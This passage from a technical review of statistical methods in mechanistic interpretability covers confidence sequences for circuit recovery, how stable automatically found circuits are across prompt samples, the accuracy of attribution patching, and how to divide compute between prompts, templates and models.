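| 13 | 0.972 | 102 | 1,875 | 357 |

The betting version needed 102 prompts to certify that the 13-head circuit's recovery was above 0.90, and 357 to certify that it was above 0.95. The Hoeffding version needed 1,875 prompts for 0.90 and could not certify 0.95 for any circuit within the limit of 2,000. Its formula gives about 25,000 prompts for the 13-head circuit at 0.95, about 70 times as many as the betting version needed.

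Much of the first figure comes from a setting of the method. Asiaee limits the bets to at most 1/2, so even a perfect score multiplies the capital for m = 0.90 by no more than 1 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 1.05. Reaching 20 then takes at least

ln 20 / ln 1.05 = 61.4

or 62 prompts, and for 0.95 it takes 122. Asiaee's tests on image classifiers confirm this. When the method compared a network with an identical copy of itself, so that every score was perfect, it needed 64 and 125 prompts. The few extra prompts are due to the bets starting at zero. At the maximum bet, a steady score of 0.972 would take 85 prompts to certify 0.90, so variation between prompts and the slow start account for only about 17 of the 102.

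Without the limit, the largest bet that cannot make the capital negative is 1/m. With perfect scores and m = 0.90, the capital would then reach 20 after 29 prompts, the same number of consecutive successes that the earlier formula requires for a success rate above 90%. But a single score of 0 would permanently reduce the capital to 0. The limit of 1/2 prevents this but roughly doubles the minimum number of prompts.

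A stopping time close to the minimum is therefore weak evidence about which explanation is better. Three compressed image classifiers that agreed with the original in 98.8%, 99.0% and 99.7% of tests all took 64 prompts, the same number as the identical copy. In GPT-2, three heads reached certification at 0.90 almost as fast as 13 heads did, so certification at that level is no evidence that the other ten are needed.

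The scores also suit the method unusually well because they vary little. Their average is 0.972 on a scale from 0 to 1, so their standard deviation can be at most √(0.972 × 0.028) = 0.165, and cutting them off at 1 reduces the variation further. With 2,000 prompts, the betting intervals were about ± 0.005. For a single head whose recovery averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3, an ordinary interval at that size would be ± 0.013, even before widening it to allow for repeated checks.

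The number of samples needed before stopping varies randomly from run to run. In one borderline case with the image classifiers, five repetitions of the same certification took a median of 1,217 samples, with an interquartile range of 763 to 3,263. The figures of 102 and 357 samples are therefore better read as examples than as sample sizes to plan with.

### Coverage, targeted tests and many heads

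Asiaee checked the coverage in 500 simulated experiments for each setting, and reports values from 0.930 to 1.000 for the betting version, "always at or above" the promised level. The lowest value, 0.930, came from the 90% sequences, in a test that checked after every ten samples and stopped at the first chance to exclude a chosen value. Under the same conditions, coverage was 0.966 for the 95% sequences and 0.992 for the 99% sequences. Hoeffding's coverage was 1.000 everywhere, which shows that its intervals are wider than necessary. All these tests used an image classifier for handwritten digits. The mathematical guarantee also covers GPT-2 if the prompts are independent draws, but nobody has yet tested how it performs there.

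The method also lets researchers concentrate on interventions they expect to fail. Averaging these results would make an explanation look worse than it is, so researchers weight each result by the probability of choosing that intervention under the original plan divided by its actual probability. A fixed share of the interventions still follows the original plan to prevent extreme weights. The estimand stays the same, but targeting likely failures did not save samples in Asiaee's matched tests. Showing that a poor explanation was below 0.70 took a median of 88 samples with ordinary random sampling and 118 when the sampling followed earlier failures. Certifying a good explanation above 0.90 took 1,217 and 3,800 samples, respectively.

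Comparing two explanations on the same prompts and interventions worked better. Two ways of compressing the digit classifier differed by 0.033 in fidelity. Hoeffding's interval for the difference was ± 0.067, too wide to tell which was better, but the betting interval was ± 0.016, which was narrow enough.

A confidence sequence protects against repeated checks of one quantity, but testing many heads still requires a correction. With Bonferroni, each of 144 heads gets a risk of 0.05/144, so the gambler's capital must reach 2,880 instead of 20. Under the same limit on bets, a head with perfect recovery on every prompt would need at least 164 prompts to be certified above 0.90, compared with 62 for a head chosen in advance.

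## Circuits found from different samples of prompts

A scan that covers the connections (edges) between heads as well as the heads themselves usually produces a circuit. Many automatic methods score every edge on a sample of prompts, rank the edges by average score and keep those above a cut-off. Each average has a standard error, but the circuit doesn't show it because each edge is either included or left out.

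### Small errors near the cut-off

Suppose six edges compete for the last three places in a circuit. Their true average effects are almost equal, and the effects vary between prompt pairs with a standard deviation of 0.25 (a CV of about 0.5). With 25 pairs, each average has a standard error of 0.05. Two such samples might give these results:

| Edge | True average | Sample 1 | Sample 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
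| A | 0.53 | 0.57 (kept) | 0.55 (kept) |
| B | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.54 (kept) | 0.46 |
| D | 0.49 | 0.52 (kept) | 0.47 |
| E | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.54 (kept) |
| F | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.51 (kept) |

Every average is within 0.06 of its true value, yet edge A is the only edge that both samples keep, so their Jaccard index is 1/5, or 0.20. If the circuit also included 17 edges far above the cut-off, both samples would keep them all, and the index would be 18/22, or 0.82. The overlap therefore depends on how many edges lie near the cut-off as well as how precise the scores are.

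More prompts help to rank some of these edges correctly. If the errors are independent, D ranks above C, the better edge, 39% of the time with 25 pairs and 4% with 1,000. But if their true averages differed by 0.002 instead of 0.02, D would still rank above C 43% of the time with 1,000 pairs. GPT-2 small has tens of thousands of edges, so some are likely to be nearly tied around any cut-off. Choosing the wrong one of two nearly tied edges hardly affects how well the circuit works, but it lowers the Jaccard index as much as losing the most important edge.

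The number of edges that appear in the circuit from one sample but not in the circuit from another is roughly proportional to the standard error, so using four times as many prompts should halve that number.

### Bootstrap samples, fresh datasets and paraphrases

Méloux and colleagues measured both how much edge scores vary between prompts and how much whole circuits change. They used EAP-IG, a refinement of edge attribution patching that averages the gradient over several steps between the corrupted and the clean prompt. They started from the 30 edges with the largest absolute scores and added more until a path connected the input to the output.

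Méloux and colleagues repeated the circuit search on bootstrap samples of the original dataset, on freshly generated datasets and on paraphrased prompts. The average Jaccard index between circuits was 0.561 for the bootstrap samples, 0.790 for the fresh datasets and 0.799 for the paraphrases. Two circuits of equal size with index J share 2J/(1 + J) of their edges, so these averages correspond to about 72%, 88% and 89% shared edges. They conclude from the bootstrap result that the method is highly sensitive to the sample of prompts.

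If sampling noise were the only cause, however, circuits from different bootstrap samples should be at least as similar as circuits from different fresh samples. A bootstrap average varies around the original dataset's average about as much as a fresh average of the same size varies around the true average. Two bootstrap samples also share the original dataset's errors, which makes their circuits more alike, if anything.

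The results for individual models and tasks suggest another cause. "Error" in this table is the share of prompts on which the circuit's prediction differs from the full model's.

| Task and model | Overlap, bootstrap | Overlap, fresh | Overlap, paraphrased | Error, bootstrap | Error, fresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 21% | 24% |
| Greater-Than, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 21% | 18% |
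| Indirect object, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 66% | 15% |
| Indirect object, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 69% | 22% |
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 11% | 3% |
| Subject-verb agreement, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | – | 80% | 77% |
| Subject-verb agreement, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – | 75% | 74% |
| Subject-verb agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – | 8% | 6% |

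On the indirect object task, the circuits for Llama-3.2-1B gave a different answer from the full model on 66% of the prompts in the bootstrap test but 15% in the test with fresh datasets. Resampling the same kind of prompts would not normally cause such a large difference. Méloux and colleagues took their original prompts from one published dataset and generated the fresh ones with code from another study, so the two tests probably used different kinds of prompts.

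The datasets may also have differed in size, but this is hard to check because Méloux and colleagues don't report how many prompts each contained. On Greater-Than, Llama-3.2-1B had similar errors in both tests but an overlap of 0.42 in one and 0.74 in the other. If size alone explained the difference in overlap, the fresh datasets would have to have been seven or eight times as large as the original.

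The figure of 0.561 is therefore an imperfect measure of sampling noise. Researchers want to know how much the circuit would change if another laboratory generated its own prompts, and the fresh datasets come closer to measuring that. The overall averages are also hard to compare, because the paraphrase test left out subject-verb agreement, a task for which GPT-2 small's circuit had a single edge that never changed. On the five combinations of task and model that all three tests include, the averages are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80.

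Changing the method's settings could alter the circuits even more. Méloux and colleagues tried seven combinations of scoring method, rule for combining scores and type of intervention on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, using the same prompts each time. They compared each circuit with the most typical of the seven. The lowest overlap was 0.086 on Greater-Than and 0.071 on the indirect object task. In one case, taking the median of the scores instead of their sum produced a circuit with 6 edges instead of 7. The two circuits shared only 2 edges, and each disagreed with the full model on 69% of the prompts.

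Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely report the average overlap between circuits from bootstrap samples. No single threshold suits every circuit, because one changed edge lowers the overlap more in a small circuit than in a large one. If two seven-edge circuits differ in one edge, they share six of eight distinct edges, an overlap of 0.75. Two 100-edge circuits can differ in 11 edges and still have an overlap of 0.80. Circuits can also be stable across samples but match the full model poorly. On subject-verb agreement, the circuits for Llama-3.2-1B from fresh datasets had an overlap of 0.80 but disagreed with the full model on 77% of the prompts.

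### What remains with a thousand prompts

Wu and colleagues measured the effect of resampling with known sample sizes. For each task, they took about 10,000 prompts, drew four subsets of 1,000 and found a circuit from each, which gave six pairs of circuits to compare. They analysed each template separately, so differences between the circuits could not come from a changing mixture of templates. They tested two GPT-2 models and two Pythia models on three tasks.

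They compared EAP-IG with their own method, CEAP, which differs only in how it combines the steps between the corrupted and the clean prompt. Suppose an edge's activation rises by 0.9 in the first step and by 0.1 in the second, and the gradient is 1 in the first step and 5 in the second. EAP-IG multiplies the total change by the average gradient:

1.0 × 3 = 3.0

CEAP multiplies each step's change by that step's gradient:

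0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4

The second number is closer to the edge's real contribution, because the gradient was steep only while the activation was hardly changing. Wu and colleagues prove that if the output is a sum of separate branches, CEAP ranks the branches by how much patching each one changes the output, but EAP-IG can get this order wrong.

CEAP's circuits overlapped more than EAP-IG's, or about as much, and worked about equally well. Since both methods used the same prompts, some of the instability seen with EAP-IG came from its scoring formula. The rest did not disappear with 1,000 prompts. At that size, an edge with a CV of 1 still has a standard error of 3.2% of its average, so edges within a few percent of the cut-off can move in and out. (The six comparisons are not independent either, since each subset appears in three of them.)

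Bayat Makou and colleagues used a similar sample size with a different method, ACDC, which goes through the edges and removes each one if doing so changes the model's output by less than a threshold. They found 75 circuits for the copying task, using three samples of new words and prompts for each model in each of five conditions (four groups of words, from rare to common, and a mixture). They used 1,050 prompts to find each circuit and 225 others to test it.

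The overlap in this table is the average between samples of the same condition. The last column compares a circuit's accuracy on another sample's test prompts with its accuracy on its own sample's test prompts.

| Model | Overlap | Accuracy on another sample ÷ accuracy on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.990 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.998 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.999 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 1.004 |
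| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 1.017 |

In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found from two samples of over a thousand prompts shared only about 56% of their edges, and 21% to 27% of the edges appeared in the circuits from all three samples. But each circuit worked as well on prompts from the other samples as on the prompts used to find it.

### Different edges, same work

A model with redundant routes can produce this result. Suppose a word can reach the output by route P or route Q, and either is enough. Removing P does almost nothing while Q is still there, so ACDC discards P. It then has to keep Q, because removing both would destroy the answer. If a slightly different sample makes Q look less useful at the start, ACDC may keep P instead, which gives a circuit with different edges that performs the same task.

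The spare routes covered only parts of the task. When Bayat Makou and colleagues removed all of a circuit's edges and left the rest of the model intact, accuracy fell to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits and to at most 0.44% for the others. If the model had contained a second complete circuit that shared no edges with the first, it could still have done the task.

They also tested whether edges found for only one group of words were specialised for those words. They added these edges to the edges that all conditions shared and measured the gain in accuracy. The average gain on the other conditions was 81% to 97% of the gain on the edges' own condition, depending on the model. The edges' advantage on their own condition was small (1.6 to 2.9 percentage points) but statistically significant.

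The advantage disappeared when Bayat Makou and colleagues set the removed activations to zero instead of taking them from corrupted prompts. They see this as a sign that the advantage came from the type of intervention. The results from the larger models are weak evidence for this, because zeroing the activations reduced their accuracy almost to zero and left little room for a difference to appear.

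Circuits also transferred better from rarer words to more common ones than the other way around. In Pythia-1.4B, the scores were 92.1% and 71.7%, respectively. The circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the edges in the circuits for common words, which probably explains the difference.

The test could not detect very small advantages. It also could not show whether two groups of words use the same edge at different positions in the text, because ACDC keeps or removes an edge at all positions at once.

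The positive control shows what the same analysis finds when a model does have two mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small models to follow one of two rules, depending on the first token of the prompt. One rule was to copy a token from earlier in the prompt, and the other was to answer from a memorised table. In six models, a separate test confirmed that the rules relied on different components. The overlap was 0.789 between circuits for the same rule and 0.211 between circuits for different rules. Adding the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

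These figures suggest comparing the overlap between two kinds of prompts with the overlap within each kind. In the positive control, overlap fell from 0.789 within a rule to 0.211 between rules. In Pythia-1.4B, it fell only from 0.385 within a group of words to 0.366 between groups. An overlap of 0.366 is little evidence of separate mechanisms here, because new prompts of the same kind give almost the same figure. Researchers who compare circuits for two kinds of prompts therefore need repeated samples of each kind. Even a clear drop in overlap is only a reason to test whether the circuits transfer.

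A replication on subject-verb agreement gave similar results in the same five models. Pythia-410M was the only model in which a circuit had a significant advantage (1.9 points) on its own group of words. Both tasks are simple, and all the models belong to one family, so the results do not show that low overlap is harmless in general.

How a researcher runs the circuit can also hide differences between circuits. If a component has at least one edge in the circuit, many studies leave all its outgoing edges intact, including those the search rejected. When Bayat Makou and colleagues did this with the edges shared by all conditions, accuracy was 22 to 85 percentage points higher than with the selected edges alone. A transfer test should therefore keep only the selected edges.

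### Noise that shrinks and ambiguity that stays

Overlap between samples measures whether a procedure selects the same edges again, not whether other edges could also do the task. If two routes worked equally well, a fixed algorithm with unlimited prompts would always choose the same one, and the overlap would rise to 1. Méloux and colleagues use "instability" for edges that change between samples and "non-identifiability" for cases where more than one circuit could do the task. In GPT-2 small, they found that the overlaps formed several clusters, which suggests that the search can find more than one stable circuit.

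Repeating the search with more prompts helps to distinguish sampling noise near the cut-off from edges that are practically tied. Suppose two samples give circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.56, so about 28% of each circuit's edges are missing from the other. If sampling noise is the cause, four times as many prompts should reduce this to about 14%, which is an overlap of about 0.75. If the overlap barely changes, many edges may be practically tied, and a transfer test is more useful than an even larger sample.

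Researchers can also combine the circuits from several samples. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend extracting at least three circuits and keeping the edges that appear in at least two. A stricter rule can leave a circuit that no longer works. If half the samples yield route P and the other half route Q, requiring agreement among all samples removes both. The edges that appeared in all five conditions recovered only 13.7% to 71.4% of the full circuits' accuracy, and the largest model had the lowest figure. Edges that appeared in at least three of the five were enough in the four larger models.

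*CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) proposes a similar vote over pruning settings instead of samples of prompts. The method takes a map of how a model's features influence one another on a single prompt, prunes it under several settings, and records how often each edge survives. Edges that survive every time form the "core", those that survive at least half the time are "contingent", and the rest are "noise". Under nine settings, the average overlap between two pruned maps was only 0.33 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.35 in Llama-3.2-1B.

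On 20 prompts, patching the core features moved the output 57% as far towards the source prompt's answer as patching everything that any setting had kept. Patching a random selection of the same size moved it 20% as far. The core therefore contains influential features, but the vote is no evidence about other prompts, because all the votes come from the same prompt. The label "noise" can also mislead, since an edge that survives only the loosest settings may have a small but real effect.

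### What patching one component at a time leaves open

Some ambiguity comes from the choice of interventions. Suppose head A feeds head B, and B's output b always equals A's output a unless a researcher overrides it. Both are 0 on the clean prompt. Consider two possible formulas for the model's answer score:

- a + b
- a + b + a(b − a)

| Intervention | a | b | First formula | Second formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
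| Patch A and let B respond | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Patch B alone | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Patch A and hold B at its clean value | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Patch both | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Patching one head at a time gives the same results under both formulas, whatever values the researcher uses, because the extra term is zero whenever B responds normally to A or A keeps its clean value. More single-head patches would therefore not show which formula is right, but one patch that sets both heads could.

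*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* calculates how much patching one head at a time leaves undetermined when the connections are linear. A cubic polynomial for two heads has 10 coefficients, and this method can determine at most 7 independent combinations of them, leaving at least 30.0% undetermined. For five heads, it can determine at most 16 of 56, leaving at least 71.4% undetermined.

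Because real connections are not exactly linear, single patches provide some evidence about interactions. In 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, single patches could in principle distinguish all the formulas in the class tested. But in 171 of those runs, for the interaction predicted by the connection, the mean squared difference between competing predictions was more than ten times as large with joint patching as with single patches. If the noise is similar, single patches would need more than ten times as many measurements in those 171 runs for the same precision.

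The same study also measures the interaction directly. Let Y(u, v) be the margin when head A has output u and head B has output v, and let 0 stand for a head's clean output. The contrast is

T = [Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0)] − [Y(0, v) − Y(0, 0)]

The first bracket is B's effect when A has changed, and the second is its effect when A is clean. If T is zero, B's effect is the same in both cases. Calculating T requires two runs that ordinary patching omits, one with both outputs replaced and one with A replaced and B held at its clean value.

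The researchers applied this to the two connected kinds of head in GPT-2 small described earlier, the later of which copies the right name. The 2.62% given there is the typical contrast in the median run, as a percentage of the copying head's usual effect. The largest contrast within a run had a median of 17.4%, so an interaction that is small on average can still be larger in some states.

The replication on 24 new prompts had two preregistered criteria. The median contrast in each template had to be below 0.10 logits and below 1% of the range of the copying head's effect. All eight templates met both, with medians between 0.52% and 0.88% of the range. The 1% limit is less strict than it sounds, because the range was about 6.5 times the usual effect, which makes the limit about 6.5% of the usual effect.

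Another registered comparison, with heads that have no known role in the task, was inconclusive. Only 111 of 268 contrasts for those heads exceeded ten times the rounding error, compared with all 281 for the heads in the circuit. The plan required every criterion to be met, so the researchers still treat the result as exploratory. It is good evidence that the interaction was small for these heads and prompts, but not that such interactions are small in other circuits.

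A more flexible formula fitted to the single-head patches did not substitute for the missing runs. With terms up to the third power, it predicted the contrasts with a median error of 7.45 logits, while predicting zero for every contrast gave an error of 0.010.

### Testing a circuit that is already fixed

Whether a circuit works is a separate question from whether it is unique. Once the edges are fixed, a researcher can run the circuit on fresh prompts and treat each score as an ordinary observation. The prompts must be fresh, as when testing a top-ranked head, because measuring a circuit's error on the prompts used to find it tends to make the error look too low. Méloux and colleagues measured error this way, as is common.

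In 2024, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, proposed formal tests for fixed circuits. Three of them describe an ideal circuit:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to outperform each other on a random prompt.
- Independence: with the circuit disabled, the model's scores should be unrelated to those of the intact model.
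- Minimality: removing any edge should matter more than removing an edge from a random path added to the circuit.

They applied the tests to six published circuits. The two circuits that programmers had built into artificial models behaved as expected. The four found in trained models met the criteria to varying degrees. The circuit for continuing repeated text passed two of the three tests, and the circuit for completing code documentation passed the minimality test. Removing 20% of the edges from two of the circuits had little effect on how well they matched the model.

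In all three tests, a circuit passes unless the data show a fault, so a small experiment makes passing easier. In the equivalence test, Shi and colleagues accepted a circuit if its chance of outperforming the model could be between 40% and 60%. Suppose the circuit does worse than the model on 8 of 10 prompts. If the true chance of doing worse were 60%, a result at least this bad would occur 17% of the time, so the circuit passes. If it does worse on 80 of 100 prompts, it clearly fails. The test also ignores the size of the differences, so a circuit that scores slightly below the model on every prompt fails even if the gap is too small to matter.

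Shi and colleagues also proposed two tests that compare a circuit with randomly chosen circuits. The sufficiency test compares how closely they match the full model. The partial necessity test checks whether disabling the circuit does more damage than disabling a random one. Showing with 95% confidence that a circuit beats more than 90% of random circuits requires it to beat 29 out of 29, by the same formula as for prompts without a failure. The sample here consists of random circuits, so adding more of them does not make up for having tested on only a few prompts.

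The difficulty of comparing a circuit with random ones depends on which random circuits the researcher chooses. All 75 circuits found by Bayat Makou and colleagues beat 100 random sets with the same number of edges. This is an easy test, because edges drawn at random may not form a path from the input to the output. Shi and colleagues suggest making the test harder by using larger random circuits, which are more likely to contain the parts that matter.

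## Dividing a limited compute budget

Patching one head on 200 prompt pairs takes 600 forward passes, and every further component adds another 200. With C components and n pairs,

cost of an exact scan = n × (C + 2) forward passes

The 2 stands for the clean and corrupted runs, which all the patches on a pair share. For GPT-2 small's 144 heads and 200 pairs, the total is 29,200 runs, of which 28,800 are patched and 400 are clean or corrupted. Smaller components, such as neurons, are far more numerous. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and token position for a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind language model.

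### One gradient for all components

Attribution patching, which appeared earlier in its version for edges, avoids the patched runs by treating the output score as if it changed in a straight line:

estimated effect = (clean activation − corrupted activation) × gradient

The gradient is the slope of that line, taken in the corrupted run. A head's output is a list of numbers, so the researcher multiplies each change by its own slope and adds up the products. Nanda estimates that a backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, so the two forward passes and one backward pass take about as much as four forward passes per pair, however many components there are. Exact patching of every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small, takes 30,000 times as much compute.

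A straight line approximates a curve well only over short distances. In GPT-2 small, Nanda found that linear estimates were good for the outputs of single heads but poor for the first MLP layer and the residual stream (the running total of all the layers' outputs).

Even for a single head, the estimate can be near zero when the real effect is large. An attention weight can't exceed 1, so when it is close to 1 it barely changes with its input. Suppose the input is 6 in the corrupted run, giving a weight of 0.998, and −2 in the clean run, giving 0.119. The slope at 6 is 0.0025, so the formula predicts a drop of 8 × 0.0025 = 0.02, but the real drop is 0.88.

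A gradient estimate can also miss a component whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a head raises the margin by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the real effect.

Kramár and colleagues address both problems with a method called AtP*. It calculates the patched attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the later steps, which adds the equivalent of less than two forward passes per pair. To reduce cancellation, it repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocks the gradient through that layer, and averages the sizes of the resulting estimates. In GPT-2 small, these changes together could raise the compute needed from about 4 forward passes per pair to about 30. They recommend the full method for a single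 pair. Cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompt, so for many pairs they recommend the attention correction alone for heads and plain attribution patching for neurons.

### Putting a limit on what the gradients missed

A component with a misleadingly high estimate does little harm, because an exact test will expose it. A component with a misleadingly low one never gets an exact test. Kramár and colleagues therefore propose a check on the components that didn't make the shortlist:

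1. Draw a random subset of these components and a random prompt pair, patch the whole subset at once, and record the effect. Repeat this many times.
2. For each component, compare the average effect of the subsets that include it with the average effect of those that don't. The difference is an estimate of the component's own effect.
3. Use a t-test to find the largest effect that each component could still have at the chosen confidence level. The highest of these limits is the bound for the whole group.

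Every run adds information about all the remaining components, so the check takes little compute when there are many prompt pairs. It needs no Bonferroni correction, because the researcher claims that every component's effect is below the bound, and the least certain component sets that bound. The method assumes that the effect of patching several components together is about the sum of their separate effects, which is doubtful for heads that back each other up.

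### How wrong the estimates are in practice

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared estimated and exact effects for 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest exact effects, they expressed the average error as a share of the range of exact effects. This error was 15% to 22% on the indirect object task and 42% to 69% on factual recall, in five models each.

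For choosing a shortlist, the order of the heads matters more than the size of the errors. On the indirect object task in GPT-2, attribution patching put 19 of the 20 most important heads in its own top 20. But it underestimated the effect of head 11 in layer 4 by a factor of 4.4, and so ranked it 27th instead of 7th. To flag such errors, Zhang and Wang estimate the curvature that the linear approximation ignores and divide it by the attribution patching estimate. This ratio was 1.32 for the head, well above their warning threshold of 0.3. Correcting for curvature moved the head up to 12th, which would still have left it out of a shortlist of ten.

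The approximation fails altogether in some models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) applied both methods to π0.5, a model that controls robots, and found a correlation of only 0.089 between estimated and exact effects. The type of instruction change with the largest positive estimated effect had a negative exact effect. Researchers should therefore check the approximation in each new model. Patching all 144 heads exactly on five of the screening pairs would reveal a failure of this kind and takes 720 extra runs.

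A few exact measurements can also help correct the other estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, patched a varied sample of neurons exactly on one prompt, took the median error, and added it to the estimates for the rest. In Gemma-2-9B, this left 17% to 26% less error than using the same computing time on the neurons with the largest estimates.

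A separate correction for each head, learned over many prompts, reduced the error in estimated average effects by 75% to 79% on factual recall, but raised it by 52% on the indirect object task in Qwen2.5-7B. The paper projects that such corrections, where they help at all, save more compute than it takes to learn them only after 500 to 2,700 prompts. A study with 200 prompt pairs is below that range and does better to use its compute to test the heads with the largest estimated effects.

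### A two-stage design

Suppose a researcher screens all 144 heads by gradients on 200 pairs, then patches the ten highest-ranked heads exactly on 200 new pairs:

| Step | Calculation | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient screen | 200 × 4 | 800 |
| Exact test of ten heads | 200 × (10 + 2) | 2,400 |
| Both stages | | 3,200 |
| Exact scan of all heads | 200 × (144 + 2) | 29,200 |

The two stages use 11% of the compute of the exact scan. They need 2,000 patched runs, which is 7% of the exact scan's 28,800. For the ranking, it is better to average the absolute values of the estimates, as Kramár and colleagues do, so that opposite effects don't cancel.

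The design that uses fewer passes is also better for the ten heads. Fresh pairs remove the selection bias, and the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/10 instead of 0.05/144. With 200 independent pairs, the experiment has 80% power for effects with a CV of up to 3.9, compared with 3.2 in the full scan. If the researcher used all 29,200 passes this way, the second stage could include about 2,370 pairs, and its standard errors would be less than a third as large as with 200 pairs.

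The experiment can show that these ten heads matter, but not that the other 134 don't. Someone who wants to describe a whole circuit needs a longer shortlist, the random-subset check, or both. A shortlist of thirty heads would have included the one that attribution patching ranked 27th, and would have taken 7,200 passes in total, a quarter of what the exact scan requires.

### Prompts per template

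New templates raise the effective sample size most, but someone has to write and check each one. If ρ is again the intra-template correlation, the best number of prompts per template is

m = √((cost of a template / cost of a prompt) × (1 − ρ) / ρ)

The formula comes from finding the m that minimizes the product of total compute and the variance of the average. If a template takes as much compute as 30 prompts and ρ is 0.3, then m = √(30 × 0.7 / 0.3) = 8.4. The table shows what a compute budget equivalent to 1,000 prompts allows in this case.

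| Prompts per template | Templates | Total prompts | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 4 | 29 | 116 | 61 |
| 8 | 26 | 208 | 67 |
| 16 | 21 | 336 | 61 |
| 50 | 12 | 600 | 38 |

Using half or twice the best number reduces the effective sample size by only about 9%, so a rough guess at ρ is enough. If ρ were 0.1, the best number would be 16.

The compute needed for a prompt includes all the patches run on it. An exact scan of 144 heads takes a lot of compute per prompt, so it is better to use few prompts per template, while a gradient screen allows more. If adding templates takes no extra work, for example because a large collection already exists, it is best to use one prompt from each.

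### Where to spend more

Suppose both stages of the design above use 50 pairs from each of four templates, and the researcher has compute left over. They could extend the experiment in several ways. The compute for each is given below in forward passes of GPT-2 small.

| Change | Total cost | What it improves |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as many pairs from the same templates | 6,400 | Precision for those four templates |
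| 40 templates of 5 pairs instead of 4 of 50 | 3,200, plus the writing | Precision for the task in any wording |
| A shortlist of 30 heads instead of 10 | 7,200 | The chance of including a head with too low an estimate |
| The same experiment in a second model of this size | 6,400 | Evidence that the result isn't peculiar to one model |
| The same experiment in GPT-2 XL instead | about 56,000 | Evidence about behaviour that the small model lacks |

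If a claim is about a task, adding templates should come before adding pairs, because more templates add no forward passes. Adding pairs is worthwhile once there are enough templates, or if the claim covers only the four templates in use.

If a claim is about language models in general, testing a second model is usually a better use of compute than measuring the first very precisely. The earlier test of retrieval heads found larger query weights in one model and smaller ones in another, a difference that no number of prompts in a single model could have revealed. Two models are still a small sample from which to generalize.

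Patching experiments need more compute on a larger model because each forward pass takes longer and there are more components to patch. GPT-2 XL takes about 17 times as much computation per pass as GPT-2 small and has 1,200 heads. An exact scan of those heads on 200 pairs would take as much computation as 4.2 million passes of the small model. If the small model already performs the task, it is the better model for developing the experiment.

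### The case for five or ten pairs

Many interpretability researchers have good reasons to use far fewer than 200 pairs, and a common one is speed. Someone exploring a model may try dozens of ideas in a day, most of them wrong, and measuring the wrong ones precisely is a waste. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish this exploratory work, in which researchers patch one component at a time to form hypotheses, from confirmatory work, in which they patch many together to test a proposed circuit.

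But speed is a better reason to choose a method that needs less compute than to use fewer prompts. A gradient screen on 200 pairs takes 800 passes, while an exact scan of the same heads on eight pairs takes 1,168. Small samples are still quicker when someone has to write each prompt by hand or when the gradient approximation fails.

An effect that takes hundreds of prompts to detect can still be important, because the number needed depends on how consistent the effect is across prompts, however large its average. If effects follow a normal distribution with a CV of 0.5, eight random pairs all show the same direction as the average 83% of the time. With a CV of 2, this happens only 5% of the time, even if the average is just as large. An average can also be small because the effect is confined to a few prompts. For example, Kramár and colleagues saw components that responded only to one particular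 name.

One prompt can prove that something occurs, as defenders of small samples also point out, but it doesn't justify going from "this head can do X" to "this is an X head". In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) re-examined a head in Pythia-160M that earlier researchers had labelled a "previous-token head". The head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of 150 examples of ordinary text (Wilson interval 34% to 50%). The label came from work on indirect object prompts, where it may fit better, but it doesn't describe what the head does in general.

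Close reading of a single prompt can reveal things that an average hides, which is the best argument for small samples. For example, printing every token's attention may show that a head attends to a comma instead of a name, which nobody would have thought to measure. But a researcher with 200 results can still read individual prompts, and can choose which ones, such as the three with the largest effects and the three with the wrong sign. They can then use the other results to see how common the pattern is.

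Five to ten pairs are enough for some purposes:

- showing that a component can change the answer, or that a supposed rule has an exception (one pair will do);
- checking the code, since patching nothing should give a recovery of 0 and patching the whole final residual stream should give 1;
- choosing which ideas, layers or token positions to study with more prompts;
- showing that the average effect of one component, chosen in advance, is not zero, if the pairs are independent and the effect is consistent;
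- describing those particular prompts, if nobody generalises from them.

Small studies are also more convincing when the criteria come first, as in the replication on 24 new prompts described earlier.

### Sample sizes in courses and tools

Teaching material recommends larger samples than its own demonstrations use. Northeastern University's *Week 3*, a page from a course on interpretability, gives these guidelines. (Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour, and probing means training a simple classifier on the activations.)

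| Purpose | Minimum | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring accuracy | 100 | 500 to 1,000 |
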